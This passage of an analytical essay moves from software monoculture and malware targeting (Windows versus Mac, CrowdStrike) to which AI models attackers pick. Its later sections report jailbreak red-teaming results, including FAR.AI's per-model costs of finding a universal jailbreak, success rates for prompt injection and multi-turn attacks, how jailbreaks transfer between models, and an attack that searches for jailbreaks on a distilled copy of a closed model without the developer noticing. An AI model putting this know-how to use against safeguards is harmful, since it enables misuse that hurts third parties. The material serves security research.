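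By the same arithmetic, the 50% rule would halve the number of machines at risk but would not stop the worm, because at a share of 50% each infected computer would still infect ten others. To stop it, every system would need a share below 5%, which would take more than twenty systems. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven specialists, later reached a similar conclusion in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He contrasts the hundreds of varieties of South American potato with the two or three products a company might realistically use, and judges two to be little better than one. He also argues that a single system set up by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know each of them less well.

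Mixing systems can make a break-in more likely. In *Software Monoculture*, another printing of the same essay, Schneier points out that a network is only about as secure as its weakest part. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way into any one operating system, a network that uses two unrelated systems gives the attacker a 19% chance of getting into at least one, though only a 1% chance of getting into both. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) raised the related practical objection that the staff of a mixed network have to watch for weaknesses in two systems instead of one.

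### Which attacks variety stops

The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the risks in October 2007. Their report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by the source of the weakness:

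| Type of attack | Source of the weakness | Effect of using the same software everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a machine | Helps the defender, because experts can design one safe set-up for everyone |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Helps the attacker, because one flaw exposes every machine |
| Trust | Machines that rely too readily on others in their network | Helps the defender, because a mixed network offers more ways in |

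Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no figures to confirm it. They also expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software once the easy mistakes were gone. As a defence, they recommended automated diversity, which means altering each copy of a program in ways its user never notices. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at unpredictable places in memory. An attack that depends on finding a piece of code in a particular place then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

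If the code can be in any of 256 places and an attack has one guess, a worm that would have infected 19 computers infects 0.08 on average. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. The protection works only with some probability, and a crash can be as harmful as a break-in to someone who needs the machine running. It also does not help rival products, so a dominant product can become more varied and stay dominant, as a dominant species of marine bacteria can when its strains diversify.

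### Whether malware followed market share

A decade of figures for the Mac fits the idea that attackers ignore small systems. MIT Technology Review (2004) put the split between Windows and the Mac at roughly 96% to 4% and asked why anyone would write a malicious program for the 4%. Cluley (2006), in *The great Mac debate*, reported a great deal of malware for Windows and hardly any for the Mac. Krebs (2011) noted that makers of crimeware kits, which let people build malware without much skill, had until then focused almost entirely on Windows. Known instances of Mac malware rose from practically none in 2003 to about 250 in April 2012, according to figures from the antivirus company Kaspersky cited by MacSurfer.

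The difference was still enormous after the Mac's market share had grown. In MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015), the analyst Rich Mogull estimates that all the malware ever found for OS X, then over 14 years old, amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) puts Windows at about 91% of personal computers in April 2016 and the Mac at 7.5%, or about 12 Windows machines for every Mac. If malware had been proportional to market share, there would have been one malicious program for the Mac for about every 12 on Windows.

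By Mogull's estimate, Windows had more than 8,700 times as much malware in one year as the Mac had in its entire history. If attempts grow with share as $p^a$, as in the first section, $a$ would have to be above 3.6 to produce that ratio. The ratio overstates the effort attackers put into Windows, because they can automatically generate thousands of variants of one program, but $a$ is probably still above 1.

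The Mac is also a good example of a type that is rare but not new. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) reports that researchers in an annual hacking contest found unknown flaws in it in 2009, 2010 and 2011. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, a security researcher sees no big difference in security between Windows 7 and the Mac system of the time. Macs could therefore be hacked, and their users were safer largely because criminals had little interest in attacking Macs.

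Attackers do not always target the most popular software. In 2001 more than half of all websites ran on Apache, a free web server, but the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's less popular server. Ease of attack evidently mattered more than popularity in that case. It may have mattered on desktops too, but the two effects are hard to separate there because Windows was both the most popular system and the one with a reputation for weak security.

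### O'Donnell's threshold

Adam O'Donnell, a security researcher, asked in 2008 how popular the Mac would have to become before criminals earned more by attacking it than by attacking Windows. He assumed that all computers were equally valuable to an attacker, that every Windows user had antivirus software and that no Mac user did. If the software stops a fraction $d$ of attacks and Macs have a share $m$, the two targets are equally profitable when

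$$(1-d)(1-m) = m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

With $d$ at 80%, the threshold is one sixth, or 16.7%. In another example from Arce, Macs make up 4% of computers and Windows machines 85%, and Macs stop 80% of attacks. Attackers would still prefer Windows unless it stopped more than 99% of attacks.

In April 2012, the Flashback malware infected about 700,000 Macs. Rik Farrow points out in *Musings* (2012) that Macs had only about 11% of the market, well below the threshold. O'Donnell explains in MacSurfer that antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed. In a test that March, the weakest product detected 93.1% of malware, which lowers the threshold to 6.5%.

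O'Donnell's assumptions about who uses antivirus software matter more than its detection rate, however. ITPro's *Why a vulnerable Mac is not necessarily an insecure one* reports a survey in which 75.5% of Windows users and 50% of Mac users had it. Putting those figures into the equation, and assuming that the software works equally well on both systems, gives very different thresholds:

| Attacks that antivirus software stops | Threshold under O'Donnell's assumptions | Threshold with the survey's figures |
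|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% | 39.8% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 36.8% |
| 93.1% | 6.5% | 35.7% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% | 33.0% |

Better antivirus software hardly lowers the threshold in the last column because a quarter of Windows machines have none, and those machines alone outnumber the Macs. This would explain why most malware stayed on Windows after the Mac passed 6.5%, but not why Flashback happened. A better explanation for Flashback is that Macs were unusually easy to attack at the time. Flashback used a flaw in Java, a widely used software platform, that Apple left open for 48 days after Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix.

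The equation also omits the effort of changing targets. Criminals could buy ready-made tools for attacking Windows but, as Scientific American explains, had to build their own for the Mac. This raises the threshold, while competition between attackers lowers it, since the first criminal to attack Macs has the whole market and Windows attackers share theirs. An exact threshold is therefore not very credible.

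According to the equation, a smaller rival also becomes a more attractive target when the leader improves its defences. A rare type's protection therefore depends partly on the common type remaining easy to attack. Small AI models could likewise become more attractive targets if the leading developers made theirs much harder to break.

### Windows' share after the worms

The available figures show no large move away from Windows after the worms. Geer and colleagues cite one estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97%. *Diversity as defense* (2004), a post on the NANOG network operators' mailing list, puts Microsoft's share at 97% in January 2004, after Slammer and Blaster. These figures measure different things, so they cannot show a change of a point or two, but they would show a mass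 departure. Gruber (2006) puts the Mac's share at about 6% in the United States and quotes Seltzer, who thought the Mac's overall share had not moved much in the previous few years.

The Mac grew later. By Arce's figures, Windows' share of desktops had fallen to about 91% by April 2016. The effective number of desktop systems rose from about 1.06 in 2004 to 1.20 in 2016, assuming the Mac was the only alternative to Windows in 2004 and counting all systems other than those two as one in 2016. This change was small, and much of it had causes other than malware. InternetNews' *Malware Threatens Mac Users* (2008) attributes the Mac's revival to the success of the iPod and frustration with Windows Vista. Vista's security probably caused some of that frustration, since its constant requests for permission were among its most disliked features.

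Malware persuaded some people to leave Windows. Cluley, who worked for an antivirus company, publicly suggested that home users consider buying a Mac, and received abusive email from around the world for it. But too few people followed such advice for it to threaten Microsoft.

Arce offers a model in which attacks do keep two systems alive. Users like a popular system unless malware spoils it, and attackers go wherever they expect the larger return. Let $s$ be the leader's share, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the chances that an attack on the leader and on its rival succeeds. Arce multiplies the value of a successful attack, which grows with a system's share, by the proportion of users who choose that system. The share therefore counts twice, and attackers are indifferent between the two when

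$$u_1 s^2 = u_2(1-s)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s}{1-s} = \sqrt{\frac{u_2}{u_1}}.$$

On this account, a company must cut its vulnerability to a quarter to double its share relative to its rival's. Two equally secure systems would have equal shares, which is hard to reconcile with Arce's own market figures. For Windows to be 12 times as popular as the Mac, the Mac would have to be almost 150 times as vulnerable, but researchers thought the two were about equally hard to break. Even if share counted only once, as in O'Donnell's equation, the Mac would have to be 12 times as vulnerable. The model may describe one pressure on market share, but something much stronger was keeping users on Windows.

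### What Microsoft changed

In January 2002, after Code Red and Nimda, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company began delaying products to fix security problems, which Geer and colleagues took as a sign that the flaws had become a bigger threat to Microsoft than lost sales. In 2004, an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default to block unwanted network connections. Vista then brought automated diversity. When Microsoft announced the feature in 2006, Geer felt vindicated but insisted that the risks of the monoculture had not changed, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

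These changes made some attacks harder, but malware remained common. From late 2008, the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched weeks earlier. Farrow reports that by 2012 the defences in Vista and later versions had done little to reduce malware. TUAW attributes part of this to attackers relying less on flaws in Windows and more on tricking people into installing malware themselves, which works on any operating system.

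Attackers also concentrated on Windows XP, which was older, less secure and still the most widely used operating system. Its users could escape many of these attacks by moving to Windows 7, which ran most of the programs they already owned. An attack on XP could therefore increase Microsoft's sales and leave its market share intact, just as a seed company keeps its share when it replaces a diseased variety with its own next release.

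### Why users stayed

People stayed with Windows largely because of the software that ran on it. Geer and colleagues describe how a company that left Windows risked being unable to exchange documents reliably with customers who still used Office, so each user's decision to stay made leaving harder for everyone else. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* explains that companies also prefer a single system because it costs less to buy and maintain and staff need to learn only one. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* found that three years after the 2003 warning, businesses still expected diversification to cost more than it would save.

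That expectation may be right for some businesses and wrong for others. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk*, worked out when diversification is worthwhile. They treated the problem as a queue, in which machines that fail together wait for the same repair staff. Suppose a company has 100 computers and can repair ten an hour. If one attack disables all of them, the average computer is out of use for 5.5 hours, and the company loses 550 computer-hours. If half of them run a different system, and separate attacks disable each half at different times, all 100 still fail, but the average falls to three hours and the total loss to 300 computer-hours because fewer machines are waiting for repair at once.

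In this example, the benefit of running two systems disappears if doing so raises the number of successful attacks by more than 83%, even before counting the cost of extra staff and training. A company with a large repair team gains less from diversifying, because its machines never wait long for repair. A company that considers only its own losses will diversify less than would be best for everyone, because its infected computers also attack other people's.

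Geer and colleagues note that other systems can suffer when Microsoft's are infected. Slammer, for instance, produced so much traffic that it slowed networks even for people whose computers were immune. This harm to other systems reduces the benefit of leaving Windows.

A large vendor may also be able to afford better defences. If a repair costs the same to write regardless of the number of users, a company with 12 times as many users as a competitor spends a twelfth as much per user. Having many identical programs can also help detect attacks. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that copies of the same application monitor themselves for attacks and warn one another, so that the first copies attacked help protect the rest.

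These advantages are plausible, but they do not show that bigger vendors patch faster. Apple was slower than Oracle to fix the flaw that Flashback exploited, even though Apple was already one of the richest companies in the world. It may have felt less pressure because it had seen fewer attacks. Slammer spread because users had not installed a patch that the vendor had already released.

### A faulty update in July 2024

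Automatic updates reach users who would never install repairs themselves, but they can also spread a mistake to every machine at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to Falcon, a program that businesses use to detect attacks. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO*. Latka puts this at less than 1% of all Windows machines and reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days. The outage can be used to test whether customers leave a supplier after a sudden, very public failure, but not to study how attackers choose their targets, because no attacker was involved.

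Most CrowdStrike customers stayed after the failure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company's gross retention fell by less than half a percentage point and remained above 97% in the quarter ending in October 2024, the first full quarter after the failure. Gross retention is the percentage of the previous year's recurring revenue that a company keeps from existing customers. In June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) said the rate was still 97%.

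These are the company's own figures, and they probably understate customers' dissatisfaction. Businesses often sign contracts for a year or more, so some that wanted to leave in October 2024 could not yet leave. Latka reports a larger fall in net retention, from 119% to 112%. That measure also counts increases in existing customers' spending. These figures suggest that customers mainly responded by increasing their spending more slowly, and that few switched to a rival.

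## Which AI models attackers choose, and what breaking each one costs

The faulty update in 2024 hurt the software's customers, but an attack on an AI model often hurts people other than its customers. Both the victim and the choice of model depend on the attacker's goal. Some attackers want a model's help with something its developer forbids, some want to reach its users, and some want to run an expensive model while someone else pays.

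### What attackers want

Someone who wants help with a weapon or a break-in needs only one sufficiently capable model that will comply, no matter how many other people use it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's safety depends largely on the advanced model with the weakest safeguards that attackers can reach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reasons similarly in its draft scheme for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing tools, including less guarded models, can already do as much. The harm falls on the victims of the weapon or break-in, so the misused model's other users have no reason to leave.

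In a prompt injection, the victims are the model's own users. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page cannot choose which assistant will read it, so an attack that works on the most popular assistant reaches the most people. But it also matters how easily each model can be compromised. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Within 15 attacks, Gray Swan compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If those rates held outside the laboratory and every victim were worth the same, an attacker would prefer Argon only if it had more than 41 times as many users. A leading assistant could easily have that many more users than an obscure one, so popularity is more likely to attract prompt injections than any other kind of attack. Users who lose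 money or data also have a reason to switch assistants.

People who steal paid access to AI models look for leaked account keys and for AI servers left open to the internet. They mostly take what they can find, though access to an expensive model sells for more. The account holder pays the bill, but replacing the leaked key solves the problem, so the victim has little reason to change models.

The best public evidence of real targeting concerns this kind of theft and comes from honeypots, decoy servers that record whoever tries to break in. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy AI servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Attackers using two internet addresses accounted for about 88% of the sessions. Over eleven days, they worked through a list of more than 70 models from nearly every large developer, asking harmless questions to find out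 which would answer. Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 sessions on its own decoys in December and January, and linked the campaign to a marketplace that resold access to AI models. The range of models on the list suggests that the attackers had no preference for the dominant one, and being rare did not protect a model from them.

Honeypots imitate badly configured servers, so they cannot record someone jailbreaking a chatbot through its own website. Because two IP addresses produced most of GreyNoise's sessions, a single operator could have changed the totals.

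To test kill the winner properly, researchers would need the number of attacks per user for each model, which neither set of honeypots can measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, in which people look for a model's flaws by attacking it with permission. But participants in an organised competition attack the models on offer, which may not be the ones a criminal would pick. AI companies could calculate attacks per user from their own logs if they agreed on what counts as an attack.

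### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

Without that figure, the next best evidence is how hard each model is to break. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's (xAI's) Grok 4.5.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Most jailbreaks combine several techniques, and these 67 allow more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The team tested these combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

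The team tested in stages to save money. It first tried each combination on eight requests in each domain. If the combination succeeded on at least half, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain. An answer counted as a success only if it satisfied three automated graders, which checked that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content. Human reviewers then labelled 600 answers. By their labels, the graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

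The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 worked on Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The headline costs are averages from the random search: the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The result is $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies that the whole search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Real attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a thrifty attacker would spend to find the first:

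$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}.$$

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate also accounts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. The estimated cost ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain.

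The two methods can give very different costs. For Grok in the cyber domain, the simple average is $24 and the thrifty attacker's cost is $206. Both methods assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking is more reliable than the prices, since Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

The full results include no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok as effective in every domain. Grok 4.3, the previous version, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, so SpaceXAI evidently fixed the weaknesses there but not those in other domains.

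The $14,200 for Claude and GPT is a minimum. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would work. Timm and colleagues convert that rate into a minimum cost, assuming that a working attack exists. They give the same minimum for Grok and Gemini in biology. The figure therefore mainly reflects how long the team searched, and we can't use it to tell whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

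The search also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the prompt based on the model's answers. These are expensive, but they work best against well-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find one, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That work would cost $1,200 at an assumed wage of $200 an hour. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw before FAR.AI's test, but skilled people can probably break a strong model for much less than a random search would cost.

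Whether the price difference affects an attacker's choice depends on the attacker's budget. An extra $14,000 would put off most lone amateurs, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could pay it and choose the most capable model, especially since a universal jailbreak is reusable. $14,200 spread over 1,000 requests is about $14 each.

### Costs and customers

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives the share of US businesses that paid each developer in July 2026, the month FAR.AI finished its tests. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the shares for October. Ramp is a payments company, so both sets of figures come from its customers' spending.

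| Model | Average cost of a universal jailbreak | Businesses paying the developer, July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | No figure | No figure |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 4% | 6.3% |

Anthropic and OpenAI each had about ten times as many business customers as SpaceXAI, and their models were far harder to break than SpaceXAI's Grok. Kill-the-winner dynamics would require the opposite pattern. An attacker looking for the capable model that was easiest to break would have picked Grok.

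SpaceXAI also didn't visibly lose business because of Grok's weakness. Its share of customers grew by more than half between July and October, and in October it grew faster than its rivals' shares. Companies may not have known about the test, or not have cared, because a stranger's jailbreak does no direct harm to a company that uses Grok to write code.

The comparison covers only three developers, so the smallest would also be the easiest to break one time in three by chance. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's data can miss free tools and purchases made outside Ramp. These omissions matter most for Google, which includes Gemini in its office software and offers it free to the public. If Gemini has as many users as its largest competitors, one of the most popular models was also one of the easiest to break, and the pattern largely disappears.

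A developer's popularity can also differ from that of any one of its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* explains that Ramp's index counts the companies that pay a developer and doesn't measure how much they use its models. Claude Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's customers therefore relied mainly on models that FAR.AI's table of costs does not cover.

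### Rankings that disagree

Other testers have ranked models differently. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* places OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fourth for resistance to common attacks, while 0DIN's *LLM Rankings* rates it the riskiest model, with failures in 492 of 1,385 tests (36%). 0DIN uses exploits that researchers have found and confirmed. Those researchers probably spend most of their time on well-known models, so 0DIN's collection may include more attacks that work on those models. This could make a popular model look weaker than an obscure one that researchers have studied less.

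Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 closed models, shows how much persistence helps attackers. Single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time, compared with 24.68% for attacks over several messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16%. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro and one version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, it rose by more than 54 percentage points, so the order broadly matches FAR.AI's.

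Cisco also found that attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast over several messages succeeded 45 percentage points less often when its reasoning mode was on. A single setting can apparently matter as much as the choice of developer. Differences in the cost of breaking two models may therefore depend more on which features each company turned on, or which requests it chose to refuse, than on how many customers it has.

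Gray Swan's newer results, from November 2026, show a smaller gap between OpenAI and Google. In its tests of safeguards against chemical weapons, one attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of breaking Astra and about 12 for Neon. Gray Swan measured single breaks, not universal jailbreaks, so its results cannot show whether the gap FAR.AI found has closed.

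Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest models to compromise through prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. A developer can therefore be good at protecting its users but less good at stopping them from misusing its model. The ranking also matters for kill-the-winner dynamics, because prompt injection gives attackers the strongest reason to prefer popular models, and the large developers had some of the best defences against it.

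Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. Only 6.1% of the AI-using businesses in Ramp's data pay for platforms that provide access to such models, though that figure leaves out people who run them on their own machines. The less common type therefore does not seem to be the safer one. If attackers mostly ignore open-weight models for now, as they once ignored the Mac, that protection will end when attackers become interested in them.

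### Whether popularity pays for better defences

A popular model brings its developer more revenue and more experience of attacks, as the first section described. More outsiders also look for flaws in it and report them, sometimes for money. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards.

Work on defences seems to affect a model's resistance to attack more than its general ability does. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at AISI broke every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

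Anthropic invested in these safeguards before it became the leader, which counts against the idea that popularity funded the work, at least in its case. The Decoder reports that 34.4% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in April 2026, about four times the share a year earlier. Fewer than one in ten of those businesses, then, were customers when Anthropic introduced the defences.

Google and SpaceXAI do not fit the idea either. Google earns far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet its model was the second easiest to break in FAR.AI's test, which suggests that money alone is not enough to harden a model. In August 2026, F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap Security Is Not* (2026) put the newly released Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its security index, but F5's later ranking puts Grok 4.7 third. F5 sells security products and tests common attacks, which a developer can learn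 to block without fixing deeper weaknesses. Still, SpaceXAI made a large improvement within a few months while only about one business in twenty was paying for its products, so a developer evidently does not need a large market share to harden its models.

Popularity may also attract more skilled attackers. A jailbreak for the leading model earns more attention, and sometimes more money, than one for a little-known model. Davies says attackers and defenders evolve together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. Skill makes a large difference. In FAR.AI's results, 77% of the experienced tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%.

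The first section's formula for losses under attack can include this effect. There, the number of attempts grew with a model's share as $p^a$ and success per attempt fell as $p^{-b}$. If the attackers' skill raises success per attempt by a further factor of $p^q$, each user's expected loss varies as

$$p^{a+q-b}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, doubling a model's share lowers its losses by 29% if its attackers are no more skilled than those of other models ($q = 0$). Its losses stay the same with $q = 0.5$ and rise by 41% with $q = 1$. FAR.AI used the same attacks on all four models, so its results can't be used to estimate $q$. A leading model could do best on such a test and still suffer the heaviest losses if the few people able to break it spend most of their time attacking it.

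## Weaknesses that different AI models share

An attack that skilled people devise for the leading model may also work on rarer models they never tried to break, in which case being rare doesn't protect those models. FAR.AI's test gives a rough idea of how often jailbreaks carry over between closed models. Of the experienced tester's 500 combinations, 231 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and all but 115 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so at least 116 were universal for both. However, the two models may have failed in different domains, and none of the combinations carried over to Claude or GPT as universal jailbreaks.

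### Why separately trained models fail together

AI companies train on much of the same public text, use similar architectures and teach their models to refuse harmful requests in similar ways. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that using models from different vendors reduces this overlap only partly. Vendors may differ in their safety training, but their training data typically overlaps, and their models may descend from the same base model or teacher model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs that nine models wrote. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

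Two models can also fail together without having anything in common, because some attacks are better than others. Ghanem uses an equation from the study of software faults that applies here too. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that attack $x$ breaks model A, and $b(x)$ the chance that it breaks model B. The average chance that an attack breaks both is

$$E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is positive when attacks that do well against A also tend to do well against B. Suppose half of all attacks never work, and the rest each have an independent 20% chance of breaking each model. Then 10% of attacks break A and 10% break B. If the failures were unrelated, 1% of attacks would break both models, but in this example 2% do. An attack that has broken A has a 20% chance of breaking B, twice the chance of an attack picked at random. A high transfer rate can therefore simply mean that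 the attack is strong.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured attack strength and model similarity separately. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten answers to each prompt. Another model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

The researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar the models were. A model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar lists are neighbours. For each pair of models, the researchers found every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in both, then divided the number of neighbour pairs the models shared by the number that appeared in either. If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours match, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

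The more alike two models were, the better a prompt's strength against one generally predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. A rare model that resembles the leader internally is therefore likely to share its weaknesses, but one that differs may still share them.

Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) examines attacks that directly change a model's internal numbers instead of its input. These attacks transferred only between models whose internal numbers had a very similar geometry. The paper gives the same explanation for why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between versions of Chameleon, a model that handles both images and text. Such internal differences may give rare models some protection, but probably less against jailbreaks written in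 ordinary language, which all chatbots learn to read.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation can make two separately trained models more alike. Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. It did include the student's own refusals, because further training can make a model lose its tendency to refuse.

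Similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student, both existing ones and new ones made for it, also worked on the teacher more often than before training. Comparing the same models before and after training gives better evidence of cause than the correlation across the 20 models.

An attacker can exploit this by training a copy of a closed model on its harmless answers, then looking for jailbreaks on the copy. The model's developer would see nothing suspicious until the attacker had a jailbreak ready. But this experiment tested only transfer from student to teacher. Transfer from a popular teacher to its less popular students matters more for kill-the-winner dynamics because, if it occurs, attackers who concentrate on the leader would also break the models that imitate it.

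### Counting the attacks that break a whole group

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues looked at how distillation affects a whole group of models. They call the measure from the first section (the fewest attacks that break a chosen fraction of a pool, divided by the pool's size) systemic adversarial robustness. For one harmful request and a pool of $M$ models, let $C(x')$ be the set of models that attack $x'$ breaks. Then

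$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V}\left\{\,|V| \;:\; \frac{1}{M}\Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge 1-\delta \right\},$$

where $V$ is a set of attacks, $|V|$ is the number of attacks in it and $\delta$ is the fraction of the pool that may survive. If no set of attacks breaks enough models, the value is 1.

For example, take two pools of six models, A to F, and four possible attacks on each pool:

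| Attack | Models it breaks in pool X | Models it breaks in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B, D |
| 3 | D, E, F | A, B, E |
| 4 | D, E, F | A, B, F |

Attacks 1 and 3 together break all of pool X, which gives it a value of 2/6, or 0.33. An attacker needs all four attacks to break all of pool Y, so its value is 0.67. A simple average would not show this difference, because every attack breaks half of its pool. Breaking only half of either pool takes one attack, which gives a value of 0.17.

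With real models, nobody can list every possible attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set the broken models aside and repeat the search on the rest. This procedure may use more attacks than necessary, and the search may miss better attacks, so the result is an upper bound on the true value. They prove that, for eight models, the procedure would use at most 3.1 times the minimum number of attacks if the search always found the best next attack. No such limit exists for the error from attacks that the search misses.

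The researchers first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. They further trained 20 programs of varied designs on labels from the same teacher model. Afterwards, the programs shared more weaknesses, and far fewer attacks were needed to break 85% of the pool. The success rate of attacks on individual programs barely changed.

For language models, the researchers used 100 harmful requests and two pools of open-weight models. The larger pool had eight models from five developers, and the smaller had five Qwen models and one Llama model. They measured each pool in its original form, after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed per request:

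| Pool | Models to break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | All | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models | All | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The number of attacks needed to break every model fell by 29% in the larger pool and 47% in the smaller one. Training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs accounted for most of the drop in the larger pool, while later training on Claude outputs accounted for most of it in the smaller pool. The models in the smaller pool were already alike before any of this training, since about 1.2 attacks could break half of them.

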